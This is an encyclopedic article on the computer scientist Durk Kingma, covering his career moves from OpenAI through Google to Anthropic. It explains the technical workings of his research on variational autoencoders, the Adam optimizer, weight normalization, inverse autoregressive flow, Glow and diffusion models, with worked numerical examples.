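# Durk Kingma: his research and his path from OpenAI to Google and Anthropic

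## Who Durk Kingma is, and how the variational autoencoder and Adam work

Diederik P. Kingma, who goes by the Frisian nickname Durk, is a Dutch computer scientist who co-invented two widely used machine learning methods. The variational autoencoder, or VAE (2013), is a generative model, which learns the distribution of its training data and can produce new samples from it. Adam (2014) is an algorithm for training neural networks, and for about a decade it or a close variant has been the usual choice for large ones. Kingma was on the founding team of OpenAI and now works at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

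Kingma, in *Durk Kingma*, his personal website, lists these posts:

- 2009 and 2012: junior research scientist at New York University, in the lab of the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun
- 2010–2012: co-founder and technical lead of Advanza, a company that found a buyer in 2016
- 2013–2017: doctorate at the University of Amsterdam under Max Welling, with the summers of 2014 and 2015 at DeepMind
- 2015–2018: founding team and research scientist at OpenAI, where he led the Algorithms team
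- 2018–2024: research scientist at Google Brain, later part of Google DeepMind
- 2024 to the present: research on large-scale machine learning at Anthropic

The October 2024 date for Kingma's move to Anthropic comes from a social media post of 1 October that appears in Maginative's *OpenAI Cofounder Durk Kingma Joins Anthropic*. He began his doctorate in 2013, which some biographical notes give as the year of the degree, and received it in 2017, a date also given in dblp's *Diederik P. Kingma*. It was the first cum laude doctorate in Amsterdam's computer science department for 30 years. The VAE and Adam both date from the first two years of his doctorate.

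### The variational autoencoder

In *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, Kingma and Welling (2013) used a common model of how data arise. An unobserved latent variable z takes a random value, and the data point x is then drawn at random from a distribution that depends on z. For an image of a handwritten digit, z might represent which digit it is and how far it slants. The researcher chooses a simple prior distribution p(z), usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each dimension. A neural network called the decoder then maps a value of z to p(x|z), which gives a probability for every possible image.

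Training should raise the probability p(x) that the model gives to real data. But p(x) adds up contributions from every value z could have taken, p(x) = ∫ p(z) p(x|z) dz, and nobody can compute this integral when it contains a neural network. Nobody can compute p(z|x) either, the distribution of latent values that could have produced a given image. Sampling from p(z|x) by running a random simulation for each data point is far too slow on a large dataset.

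Kingma and Welling added a second network, the encoder, which approximates p(z|x) in a single pass. Given x, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each dimension of z, and these define a Gaussian distribution q(z|x). The two networks then train together on one objective, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

ELBO = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) || p(z))

The first term is a reconstruction score. It measures how probable the decoder makes the original x, averaged over draws of z from q, the distribution the encoder produces for x. The second is a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. It penalizes the encoder for producing distributions that differ from the prior. Without that penalty, the encoder could map each image to its own separate region of latent space, and a z drawn from the prior would then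 usually land somewhere the decoder had not been trained on.

The name "lower bound" comes from an exact identity: log p(x) = ELBO + KL(q(z|x) || p(z|x)). A KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds log p(x). The gap between them is this KL divergence, which measures the encoder's error. Adjusting the encoder narrows the gap, and adjusting the decoder as well raises the bound, even though log p(x) itself is intractable.

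For Gaussians, the KL penalty has a closed form in which each latent dimension contributes ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). If the encoder outputs μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 for one dimension of an image, the penalty is ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), or about 0.82 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). Of this, 0.5 comes from moving the mean away from 0 and about 0.32 from making the distribution narrower than the prior. This dimension is therefore worth using only if it improves the reconstruction score by more than 0.82 nats. A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 has zero penalty but gives the decoder no information about x.

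There remains the problem of training through a random draw. A neural network learns by gradients: one calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the objective, and moves the parameters accordingly. But z is a random sample, and "draw a number from N(μ, σ²)" is not a formula one can differentiate with respect to μ or σ. A general-purpose estimator of the gradient did exist, which multiplies the objective by the gradient of log q. Kingma and Welling judged it too noisy to be practical here. They instead drew the randomness from a fixed source and wrote

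z = μ + σε, with ε drawn from N(0, 1).

This z has the same distribution as before, but it is now an ordinary function of μ and σ. If μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and the draw is ε = 0.4, then z = 1.2. Raising μ by 0.01 raises z by 0.01, and raising σ by 0.01 raises z by 0.004, so gradients can pass from the decoder through z into the encoder. This reparameterization trick works for many continuous distributions besides the Gaussian. It doesn't directly work for discrete latent variables, where a small change in a parameter either leaves z unchanged or makes it jump.

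Kingma and Welling ran small experiments, using networks with a single hidden layer on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Frey Face (photographs of one man's face), with batches of 100 images and one noise draw per image. Their main comparison was with the wake-sleep algorithm of 1995, which also trains an encoder and a decoder but alternates between two objectives that don't add up to a bound on log p(x). The VAE converged considerably faster and reached a better bound at every size of latent space they tried. Extra latent dimensions did not cause overfitting, which they attributed to the KL penalty. They also compared estimates of p(x) itself, adding Monte Carlo EM, a slower simulation-based method. They used only three latent variables for this comparison because their estimator became unreliable in higher dimensions. These results are good evidence that the training procedure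 was efficient, but not much evidence about the quality of the images, which the paper showed but did not score.

Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra arrived at the same idea independently in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (2014). Kingma and Welling acknowledged this in their paper. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) also acknowledged it in 2024, when it gave its first Test of Time award to *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*.

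As people applied VAEs to harder data, they often found that samples were blurred and latent variables went unused. The blur comes from the usual decoder, a Gaussian of fixed width, for which maximizing log p(x|z) means minimizing squared error pixel by pixel. If z leaves the position of an edge uncertain, the output with the least squared error is the average of the possible sharp images, so the edge is blurred. Researchers have responded with layered latent variables, more flexible decoders, and extra training losses that compare images by their visual features or use a second network to distinguish generated images from real ones.

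Latent variables go unused when the decoder can model the data well enough without them. A decoder that generates text one word at a time, based on the previous words, can model language tolerably well without z. Training may then settle on q(z|x) = p(z), where the KL penalty is zero and z carries no information about x. Common remedies are to raise the penalty's weight slowly from zero or to exempt a minimum amount of KL from it, a technique called "free bits" that Kingma and colleagues used in 2016, but neither removes the underlying incentive to leave z unused.

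Few people now generate images with a plain VAE, and VAEs are mainly used inside other generators. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, uses one to compress a 512 × 512 colour image into a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers per cell, which is 48 times fewer numbers. A diffusion model, which learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise, generates this grid, and the VAE's decoder turns it into pixels. The KL penalty has only a tiny weight in this VAE, and the extra losses keep the output sharp. Image generators released in 2025, such as FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, kept this design. One alternative, which Boyang Zheng and colleagues proposed in October 2025, replaces the VAE's encoder with a network already trained to recognize images and trains only the decoder.

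### Adam

Training a network means adjusting millions or billions of parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures the model's errors. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of data, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, using the same learning rate for all of them. Gradients can differ greatly in size across the network, so a rate that suits some parameters is too small or too large for others. Two earlier methods gave each parameter its own rate. AdaGrad divides each parameter's step by the accumulated size of all its past gradients, which works well when most gradients are zero but makes the steps very small on long runs. RMSProp divides by the size of recent gradients only.

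Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, combined the two. (Jimmy Ba was at the University of Toronto; he and Kingma contributed equally and settled the order of their names by a coin flip over a video call.) The name is short for adaptive moment estimation. At step t, with gradient gₜ, Adam does the following for each parameter θ separately:

1. Update a running average of the gradient: mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ
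2. Update a running average of its square: vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²
3. Correct both for having started at zero: m̂ₜ = mₜ/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ/(1 − β₂ᵗ)
4. Move the parameter: θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α m̂ₜ/(√v̂ₜ + ε)

The default settings are α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. With these settings, m averages roughly the last ten gradients, and v averages roughly the last thousand squared gradients. ε only prevents division by zero.

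Suppose the first gradient is 0.1. Then m₁ = 0.01 and v₁ = 0.00001, and after correction m̂₁ = 0.1 and v̂₁ = 0.01. The ratio m̂₁/√v̂₁ is 1, so θ moves down by α. The ratio would also be 1 if the gradient were 100 or 0.0001 (ignoring ε). If the second gradient is −0.1, the running average becomes 0.009 − 0.01 = −0.001, which corrects to about −0.0053, while v̂₂ stays at 0.01. The ratio is then about −0.05, so θ moves back up by only 0.05α. Steps are about α when successive gradients are similar, and much smaller when gradients of opposite sign nearly cancel, so α is an approximate cap on the step size, which makes α easier to choose in advance. Without the correction in the third line, the first step would be about 3.2α.

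Kingma and Ba compared Adam with other optimizers on several kinds of model, using the best settings they could find for each competitor. On a simple classifier for MNIST, Adam matched SGD with momentum, and both beat AdaGrad. On film reviews, where most of the 10,000 word-count features are zero in each review, it did about as well as AdaGrad and far better than SGD. It beat the other methods on a fully connected network with two hidden layers. On an image-recognition network for the CIFAR-10 dataset, they called its advantage over SGD with momentum "marginal". They also trained a VAE with and without the correction for starting at zero, and found that training became unstable without it when β₂ was close to 1. The case for Adam was mostly that it did about as well as the best alternative on each problem, with less manual tuning.

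Kingma and Ba also offered a convergence proof for convex (bowl-shaped) losses that arrive one at a time. They argued that Adam's regret, which is the total loss it incurs minus the total for the best single choice of parameters in hindsight, grows no faster than √T over T steps, so the average regret falls to zero. The proof contains an error, which *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019; first presented in 2018) traced to an assumption that the effective learning rate α/√v never rises. The assumption holds for AdaGrad, which adds up all past squared gradients, but Adam gives old gradients less and less weight, so v shrinks after a run of small gradients and the effective rate rises.

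Their counterexample has a single parameter x between −1 and 1, and straight-line losses whose slopes repeat in the pattern C, −1, −1, with C greater than 2. The slopes in each cycle have a positive sum, so x = −1 is best. Take C = 3, with β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1, the value their formula gives. Once v has settled into its cycle, the slope of 3 moves x only about 1.05α toward −1, because that slope also raises v, which shrinks the step. The two slopes of −1 then move x back by about 0.76α and 0.97α. Each cycle therefore moves x about 0.68α toward +1, the worst point, and x ends up there. Nobody trains with β₂ = 0.1, but Reddi and colleagues also proved that for any fixed settings with β₁ < √β₂, which include the defaults, some such problem exists.

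Their repair, AMSGrad, divides by the largest v so far instead of the current one, so the effective rate can't rise. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, showed that the proof for AMSGrad wrongly treated settings that change over time as equal, and supplied a corrected proof. Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, showed that Adam can fail to converge for every choice of β₁ and β₂, using examples with slopes no larger than 3, and extended the result to several related methods.

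This probably doesn't matter much in practice. These theorems fix β₁ and β₂ first and then construct a problem on which those values fail. Heilman and Mohanty point to other work showing that if the problem is fixed first, there are settings for which Adam converges. They also remark that Adam still appears to be more widely used than AMSGrad, even though Adam has weaker guarantees.

Another criticism of Adam led to a lasting change. Image-recognition networks often made more errors on new images after training with Adam than after training with SGD with momentum. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, attributed much of this to weight decay, the practice of shrinking all parameters slightly at each step to discourage overfitting. Software libraries implemented it by adding a penalty on large parameters to the loss. Under SGD, this is equivalent to shrinking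 the parameters directly. Adam, however, includes the penalty's gradient in its running averages and divides it by √v̂, so a parameter whose gradients are typically a hundred times larger shrinks roughly a hundred times more slowly. Their variant, AdamW, leaves the penalty out of the gradient and subtracts a fixed fraction of each parameter directly. Test error on two image datasets fell by 15% in relative terms, and the best amount of decay depended much less on the learning rate. Meta trained Llama 2 with AdamW, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used it for DeepSeek-V3.

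### Adam's standing in 2025 and 2026

Adam also won the Test of Time award. ICLR (2025) called the method "the default optimizer for countless state-of-the-art models" when it announced the award. Heilman and Mohanty counted nearly 250,000 citations of the paper by July 2026, which puts it among the most cited scientific papers of all time.

Adam also has a serious competitor in Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Most of a language model's parameters are in matrices, and Adam treats each entry of a matrix as a separate number, while Muon treats the matrix as a whole. Muon keeps a running average M of the gradient, which factors as M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ lists how strongly M acts in each of a set of perpendicular directions. It then replaces M with an approximation of UVᵀ, which sets all those strengths to about 1 so that a few directions don't dominate the update. Muon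 also uses less memory because it keeps only one running average where Adam keeps two, as PyTorch notes.

Large developers have adopted Muon. NVIDIA lists Kimi K2 and GLM-5, two leading open models from China, as trained with it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using Muon for most of the model and AdamW for some parts, including the layers that turn words into numbers and back. This split is standard, so models described as "Muon-trained" usually also use AdamW for some parts.

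The size of the gain is less clear than the adoption suggests. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten rivals, several of whose inventors had claimed to train twice as fast. Much of the claimed gain came from comparisons with badly tuned baselines. Correcting the learning rate alone in one popular AdamW recipe gave up to a twofold speedup. Against a well-tuned AdamW, Muon and similar methods were about 1.4 times as fast on models of 0.1 billion parameters and only 1.1 times as fast on models of 1.2 billion, though even a 10% saving is worth having when a training run costs millions. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, found that Muon and another matrix method, SOAP, still consistently beat AdamW on larger models, with several billion parameters, trained on trillions of words or word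 fragments.

Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on small language models in *When Does Muon Actually Win?* Muon did better with equal data, but AdamW did better with equal time, because Muon's extra matrix arithmetic took up more than half of its training time. The researchers used an unoptimized version of Muon on a single chip, and they warn against assuming that the timing result applies to large systems.

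More troubling for Muon, models trained with it may do worse when developers later fine-tune them on a narrower task. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, carried out nearly 600 training runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs. Muon always gave the lower loss before fine-tuning. But once the models had seen enough data before fine-tuning, those first trained with AdamW learned the new task better and lost less of their earlier ability. When the new task was mathematics, AdamW gained this advantage at 320 tokens (word fragments) of training data per parameter for models of 30 million parameters, and at only 10 for models of 600 million. Researchers usually consider about 20 tokens per parameter efficient, so if the trend holds, most large models are already past the point where AdamW does better. Nobody has yet shown that it holds at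 the scale of DeepSeek-V4, which is thousands of times larger.

Adam also has some inertia in its favour, because most open models were first trained with it. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) found that switching such a model to Muon for fine-tuning makes it worse, though limiting the size of the changes helps. Kingma has continued to work on training algorithms himself, and the online bibliography *Diederik P. Kingma* includes two later papers on the subject, one on Adam-mini and one on DeMo.

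## On OpenAI's founding team, 2015–2018

Kingma was still a doctoral student when OpenAI announced its launch as a non-profit research company on 11 December 2015. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in the announcement (OpenAI, 2015) that it would develop AI in whatever way was "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", free of any need to make money. They named Sutskever as research director, Brockman as chief technology officer, and seven other "founding members": Kingma, John Schulman, Andrej Karpathy, Wojciech Zaremba, Vicki Cheung, Pamela Vagata and Trevor Blackwell. The co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, had committed $1 billion together with other donors, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

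OpenAI's promise to publish was looser than some coverage suggested. Fortune (2015) reported that OpenAI would make any advances public. Brockman and Sutskever wrote only that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" papers, blog posts or code, and that OpenAI would share any patents with the world. Kingma's work there fits Fortune's stronger version, since he and his co-authors released code for all four projects described below.

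In the announcement, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that AI might eventually match humans on virtually every intellectual task, and that it was hard to predict when. They also found it hard to imagine "how much it could damage society if built or used incorrectly". In response, they wanted to build a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. They didn't describe any technical work on safety. Kingma did not co-write the announcement, so it is only weak evidence of what he thought about these risks in 2015.

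Kingma calls himself "part of the founding team", while the press usually calls him a co-founder. Writers have used these labels loosely from the start. Four days after the launch, *Tech leaders found $1bn OpenAI organisation* (Bushell-Embling, 2015) applied "founding members" to the donors, including Amazon Web Services. *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (Axios, 2026) calls Karpathy a "co-founder" in the headline and a "founding member" in the first sentence. "Part of the founding team" is the safer term for Kingma, because "co-founder" can suggest that he helped conceive, fund or govern OpenAI, and the launch announcement lists him only among its engineers and scientists.

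### The Algorithms team

Kingma worked at OpenAI in San Francisco for two years and seven months. He led the Algorithms team, which did basic research and, as Kingma describes it, developed new methods "mostly for generative models".

One of his first papers there was about training speed. Each neuron in a network multiplies its inputs by a vector of weights w and adds up the results. Salimans and Kingma (2016), in *Weight Normalization*, wrote each weight vector as

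w = g·v/||v||

where ||v|| is the length of v. The number g alone now sets the length of w, and v sets only its direction. If v = (3, 4), which has length 5, and g = 10, then w = (6, 8). The network can compute the same functions as before, but training adjusts g and v instead of w, and this changes how gradient descent behaves.

Changing the length of v has no effect on w, so the gradient for v is at right angles to v. By Pythagoras' theorem, each plain gradient step therefore makes v longer. A step half as long as v, for example, lengthens it by about 12%. The gradient for v is also proportional to g/||v||, so a longer v means smaller steps. If the learning rate is too high, v grows quickly until the steps are a reasonable size. The argument doesn't strictly hold for Adam, but Salimans and Kingma saw much the same effect when they trained with it.

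The established alternative to weight normalization was batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output using its mean and standard deviation over the current batch of examples. This makes the output for one example depend on the others in the batch and adds noise, which causes problems in recurrent networks, reinforcement learning and generative models. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, both methods sped up training significantly. Weight normalization alone did not improve final accuracy. Its test error was 8.46%, compared with 8.43% for the ordinary network and 8.05% for batch normalization. Salimans and Kingma reduced the error to 7.31% by combining weight normalization with a version of batch normalization that subtracts the mean but doesn't rescale.

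Kingma's next project at OpenAI returned to the VAE. The usual encoder produces a Gaussian with no correlation between latent variables, but the true distribution p(z|x) may be tilted or curved, which leaves a gap between the ELBO and log p(x). *Improved Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow* (2016), by Kingma, Salimans and colleagues, narrowed this gap with a normalizing flow, a chain of invertible steps that turns a simple distribution into a more complicated one whose density is still easy to compute. Danilo Rezende and Shakir Mohamed had used flows for this purpose in 2015, but each of their steps passed information through a single hidden unit, so a large latent space needed a very long chain.

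Inverse autoregressive flow, or IAF, takes the encoder's usual sample z₀ and repeatedly applies

zₜ = μₜ + σₜzₜ₋₁

A neural network computes the shift μₜ and the scale σₜ for each element from the elements before it in zₜ₋₁. With two latent variables, for example, the shift of the second can depend on the value of the first, which tilts or bends a round cloud of samples. All of zₜ₋₁ is available at the start of the step, so the network can compute every shift and scale in parallel. The flow is called "inverse" because an ordinary autoregressive model runs in the opposite direction when it generates, and has to finish each element before starting the next. Tracking the density also takes little computation, because each step just subtracts the sum of the log σ values from log q.

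On MNIST, the gap between the bound and the estimated log p(x) was 3.0 nats with a plain Gaussian encoder and 1.7 nats with the largest IAF. The estimated log p(x) also rose, from −81.1 to −79.1.

On CIFAR-10 the model scored 3.11 bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode one value of an image. Lower is better, and a model that has learned nothing scores 8. The result was the best published for a model with latent variables, and close to the 3.00 of PixelRNN, the best autoregressive model. It was probably due in part to the rest of the VAE, which had a new design with many layers of latent variables. The model generated an image in 0.05 seconds, compared with 52 seconds for PixelCNN, a related autoregressive model. However, Kingma and colleagues ran PixelCNN in the simplest way and acknowledged that custom code would make it much faster.

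In December 2017 Kingma, Scott Gray and Alec Radford released a set of GPU kernels, small programs that carry out a basic operation on a graphics chip. OpenAI's *Block Sparse GPU Kernels* explains that they multiply by matrices in which whole blocks of entries are zero, and save time by skipping those blocks. A network can then be much wider for the same number of weights. The team trained a recurrent network for text with almost 20,000 hidden units, five times as wide as a dense network of similar size. It classified film reviews as positive or negative with an error of 5.01%, compared with the previous best of 5.91%. Results on CIFAR-10 improved only slightly, from 2.92 to 2.90 bits per dimension. In The Register's *OpenAI uses cunning code to speed up GPU machine learning* (2017), Kingma said the team had no "definitive view" yet of when and where the kernels help.

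### Glow

IAF put a flow inside the encoder of a VAE. In *Glow* (2018), Kingma and his OpenAI colleague Prafulla Dhariwal, who contributed equally, made the flow the entire model. To generate an image, Glow draws z from a simple distribution such as a Gaussian and runs a chain of invertible steps. To encode an image, it runs the same steps backwards. Because the encoder is an exact inverse of the decoder, training can maximize log p(x) itself instead of a lower bound. Glow built on two earlier flows by Laurent Dinh and colleagues, NICE (2014) and RealNVP (2016).

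The exact probability comes from the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

Here dz/dx is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each element of z changes with each element of x. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which the transformation stretches volume near x. Suppose z = 2x in one dimension. An interval of width 0.1 around x becomes one of width 0.2 around z. Both contain the same probability, so the density at x is twice the density at z, and the formula adds log 2. In a chain of steps, the log-determinants add up.

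The work of computing a general determinant grows with the cube of the matrix's size, and a 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 values. Glow therefore uses only operations whose determinants are quick to compute. Inside the network, an image is a grid of h × w positions with c numbers, called channels, at each position. Every step of the flow applies three operations to this grid.

Activation normalization multiplies each channel by a learned scale s and adds a learned offset. Its log-determinant is h·w times the sum of log |s| over the channels. Activation normalization replaces the batch normalization used in RealNVP, which performs worse with small batches. Kingma and Dhariwal could fit only one large image in each GPU's memory. They set the initial scales and offsets from a first batch of data, as Salimans and Kingma had done for weight normalization, and then trained them like any other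 parameter.

An invertible 1×1 convolution then mixes the channels, multiplying the c numbers at each position by the same learned c × c matrix W. For an h × w input, this step's log-determinant is h·w·log |det W|. The next operation changes only half of the channels, so without mixing the other half would never change. RealNVP reversed the order of the channels. Reordering is a special case of multiplying by a matrix, so Kingma and Dhariwal learned the matrix instead, starting from a random rotation. In a test on CIFAR-10 with everything else equal, the learned matrix scored better than reversing the channels or shuffling them in a fixed way, and added about 7% to the training time.

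The last operation, affine coupling, comes from Dinh and colleagues and does most of the modelling. It splits the channels into two halves, x_a and x_b. The half x_b passes through unchanged, and also goes into a neural network that outputs a scale s and a shift t for the other half:

y_a = s·x_a + t and y_b = x_b

If an "image" consists of two numbers, x_a = 0.4 and x_b = 1, and the network outputs s = 2 and t = −0.5 for an input of 1, then y_a = 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3 and y_b = 1. To recover x_a, the model feeds y_b = 1 into the network again, gets the same s and t, and computes x_a = (0.3 + 0.5)/2 = 0.4. The network never has to run in reverse, so it can be as complicated as one likes.

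The Jacobian of this example has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and a zero in one corner, because y_b doesn't depend on x_a. The entry in the opposite corner depends on how s and t change with x_b. It would be messy to calculate, but it doesn't affect the determinant because it is multiplied by the zero. The determinant is 2 × 1 = 2, and its logarithm is 0.69. If this were the whole flow, z would be (0.3, 1). The log-density of a standard Gaussian there is −2.38, so log p(x) = −2.38 + 0.69 = −1.69.

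Kingma and Dhariwal compared Glow with RealNVP on six image datasets, measuring bits per dimension:

| Dataset | RealNVP | Glow |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.49 | 3.35 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | 4.28 | 4.09 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 3.98 | 3.81 |
| LSUN bedrooms | 2.72 | 2.38 |
| LSUN towers | 2.81 | 2.46 |
| LSUN churches | 3.08 | 2.67 |

OpenAI's 2018 blog post accompanying the *Glow* paper lists a result of 3.55 on CIFAR-10, which would make Glow worse than RealNVP on that dataset. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the post also reports significant improvements over RealNVP.

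Glow was clearly the best flow by this measure, but not the best model. Kingma had reached 3.11 on CIFAR-10 with IAF two years earlier, and 2.90 with the sparse kernels. Dhariwal and Kingma conceded in the post that VAEs and autoregressive models did better. Glow's images attracted more attention than its scores. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, a leading machine learning conference, noted that the images were sharp, which was unusual for a model that was neither autoregressive nor a GAN (a generator that learns by trying to fool a second network).

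The best-known demonstration was face editing. Kingma and Dhariwal trained Glow on 30,000 celebrity photographs at 256 × 256 pixels, without labels. Afterwards they used the dataset's labels, such as "smiling" or "blond hair", to sort the faces into those with an attribute and those without it, and averaged the latent vectors z of each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction in latent space. Adding some of the "smiling" direction to the z of a new photograph and decoding the result gives the same face with more of a smile. They could also blend two real faces by moving in a straight line between their latent vectors, and nearly all the faces in between looked realistic.

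These were examples for people to judge by eye, and two choices made them look better. Kingma and Dhariwal lowered the images to 5 bits per colour value, which improved visual quality but slightly reduced colour accuracy. For the random faces, they also narrowed the spread of z to 0.7 of normal, because samples at full spread were noisy. This made the pictures better but less varied.

Glow could generate a face in about 0.13 seconds on one GPU, but it was large and took a lot of computation to train. The face model had six levels of 32 steps each, with about 600 convolution layers and 200 million parameters in all, and was trained on 40 GPUs. Shallower versions needed less computation but were worse at making distant parts of an image fit together. Much of the computation is probably needed because the model must be invertible. Each coupling only scales and shifts half of the numbers, so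 the model needs a great many couplings. Invertibility also requires z to have as many dimensions as x, so a flow cannot compress an image as a VAE does. Dhariwal and Kingma listed better likelihoods and architectures that need less computation as the main tasks for future work.

### DALL-E, ChatGPT and Kingma's departure

Kingma left OpenAI in July 2018, the month Glow came out. Several news outlets have nevertheless credited him with two later OpenAI products, the image generator DALL-E and the chatbot ChatGPT. According to Digital Watch's *Former OpenAI leader Durk Kingma joins Anthropic*, he played a "crucial role" in developing both while at OpenAI. Gülen (2024), in *Who is Durk Kingma, Anthropic’s latest transfer from OpenAI?*, called his role "pivotal". Quinn, in *Another OpenAI Co-founder Joins Anthropic Amid Exec Exodus*, credited his team with ChatGPT and DALL-E 3, and also wrote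 that he left OpenAI for Anthropic, although he had spent the six years in between at Google.

Kingma's time on the founding team, from 2015 to 2018, ended before OpenAI announced DALL-E in January 2021 and released ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021) lists eleven authors, and Kingma is not one of them. Stanford HAI credits John Schulman, another founding member, with leading the creation of ChatGPT.

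DALL-E depended on methods that Kingma had published as a student. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) used a VAE to compress each image into a 32 × 32 grid of tokens, each with 8,192 possible values, and then trained a network similar to a language model to predict these tokens from a caption. They described the whole procedure as maximizing the ELBO, citing Kingma and Welling, and trained both parts with Adam. Because the tokens are discrete, the reparameterization trick didn't apply directly, so Ramesh and colleagues replaced the discrete choices with a smooth approximation during training.

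Kingma doesn't appear to have said publicly why he left OpenAI. His website and career profile give only the dates. Gülen reported that he became a part-time angel investor and adviser to start-ups in 2018 and later joined Google, but according to Kingma's profile, he started at Google the same month he left OpenAI.

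## Work at Google on diffusion models, 2018–2024

Kingma joined Google in July 2018 as a research scientist at Google Brain, which merged with DeepMind in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. He writes on his website that he led research projects there on generative models for text, images and video. His first papers at Google continued older interests. They include a long introduction to VAEs, written with Welling and dated 2019 by dblp, and VideoFlow (2020), a normalizing flow for video. From late 2020 he worked mostly on diffusion models.

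Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced diffusion models in 2015, but few people paid attention until Yang Song and Stefano Ermon (2019) and Jonathan Ho and colleagues (2020) generated good images with them. Kingma contributed mainly to the theory. He led *Variational Diffusion Models* (2021), on which he shared first authorship with Tim Salimans, and a 2023 paper on training losses, written with Ruiqi Gao. He also co-authored the other four papers described below, which others led.

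### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model has a time variable t that runs from 0 (clean data) to 1 (almost pure noise). The noisy version of an image x at time t is

z = αx + σε, with ε drawn from N(0, 1) for each pixel.

As t rises, α shrinks and σ grows, usually so that α² + σ² = 1. Suppose α² = 0.8 and σ² = 0.2, so α is about 0.894 and σ about 0.447. If the noise draw is 0.6, a pixel with value 0.5 becomes 0.894 × 0.5 + 0.447 × 0.6, or about 0.716.

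Each training step uses a random image, time and noise. The network receives z and t and predicts the noise, and the loss is the squared error of that prediction. Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean image, because x = (z − σε)/α. If the network predicts 0.5 for the noise in the example, the implied prediction for the pixel is (0.716 − 0.447 × 0.5)/0.894, or about 0.55.

Generation runs the process backwards from pure noise in small steps. At each step, the network predicts the clean image, and the sampler moves slightly towards that prediction and usually adds a little fresh noise. A single big jump would produce a blurry image, because almost any image could lie behind a very noisy input, and a network trained with squared error predicts an average of the possibilities, as in VAEs. Fewer images remain possible after each step, so the predictions become sharper. Early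 models needed about a thousand steps.

A diffusion model is also a kind of VAE. The noisy versions of x are its latent variables, and its encoder just adds noise, so the encoder needs no training. Researchers can therefore train a diffusion model on the ELBO, the lower bound on log p(x) that Kingma and Welling used in 2013.

### Noising as a continuous process

By 2020 there were two families of these models, with different recipes for adding noise and for sampling. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, showed that both are approximations to continuous processes of the same form. Yang Song led the work, partly as an intern at Google Brain, and Kingma was the third of six authors. They wrote the noising as a stochastic differential equation:

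dx = f(x, t) dt + g(t) dw

In each tiny interval dt, the image drifts by f dt and receives a small random kick, g dw. A theorem that Brian Anderson published in 1982 gives the equation for the same process in reverse:

dx = [f(x, t) − g(t)² ∇log pₜ(x)] dt + g(t) dw

In this equation, time runs backwards, and the only unknown is the score, ∇log pₜ(x), which is the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable fastest. A trained denoiser supplies the score, because the score is approximately the predicted noise divided by −σ. Removing noise therefore makes an image more probable. Any standard numerical method for such equations can then generate images.

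The same score also defines a process with no randomness, the probability flow:

dx = [f(x, t) − ½g(t)² ∇log pₜ(x)] dt

Individual images follow different paths under this equation, but at every t the distribution of images is the same as in the noising process. For example, suppose the data distribution is a standard Gaussian, with f = −½βx and g² = β, where β is the rate of noising. The noising process shrinks the data just fast enough to offset the spread from the added noise, so the distribution never changes. The score of a standard Gaussian is −x, so the bracket is −½βx + ½βx = 0, and no point moves under the probability flow.

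Like Glow, the probability flow is invertible, but it is continuous. Because it is invertible, it gives log p(x) itself instead of a bound. It also allows larger steps, which let Song and colleagues cut the number of network evaluations by more than 90% without visibly changing the images.

When they kept the randomness, they got better images by adding a correction after each step, which used the score to move the image towards the right distribution for its noise level. Image quality is usually measured by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images inside an image-recognition network (lower is better). On CIFAR-10, doubling the number of steps from 1,000 to 2,000 lowered one model's FID from 4.79 to 4.74, while adding a correction after each of the 1,000 steps lowered it to 3.60.

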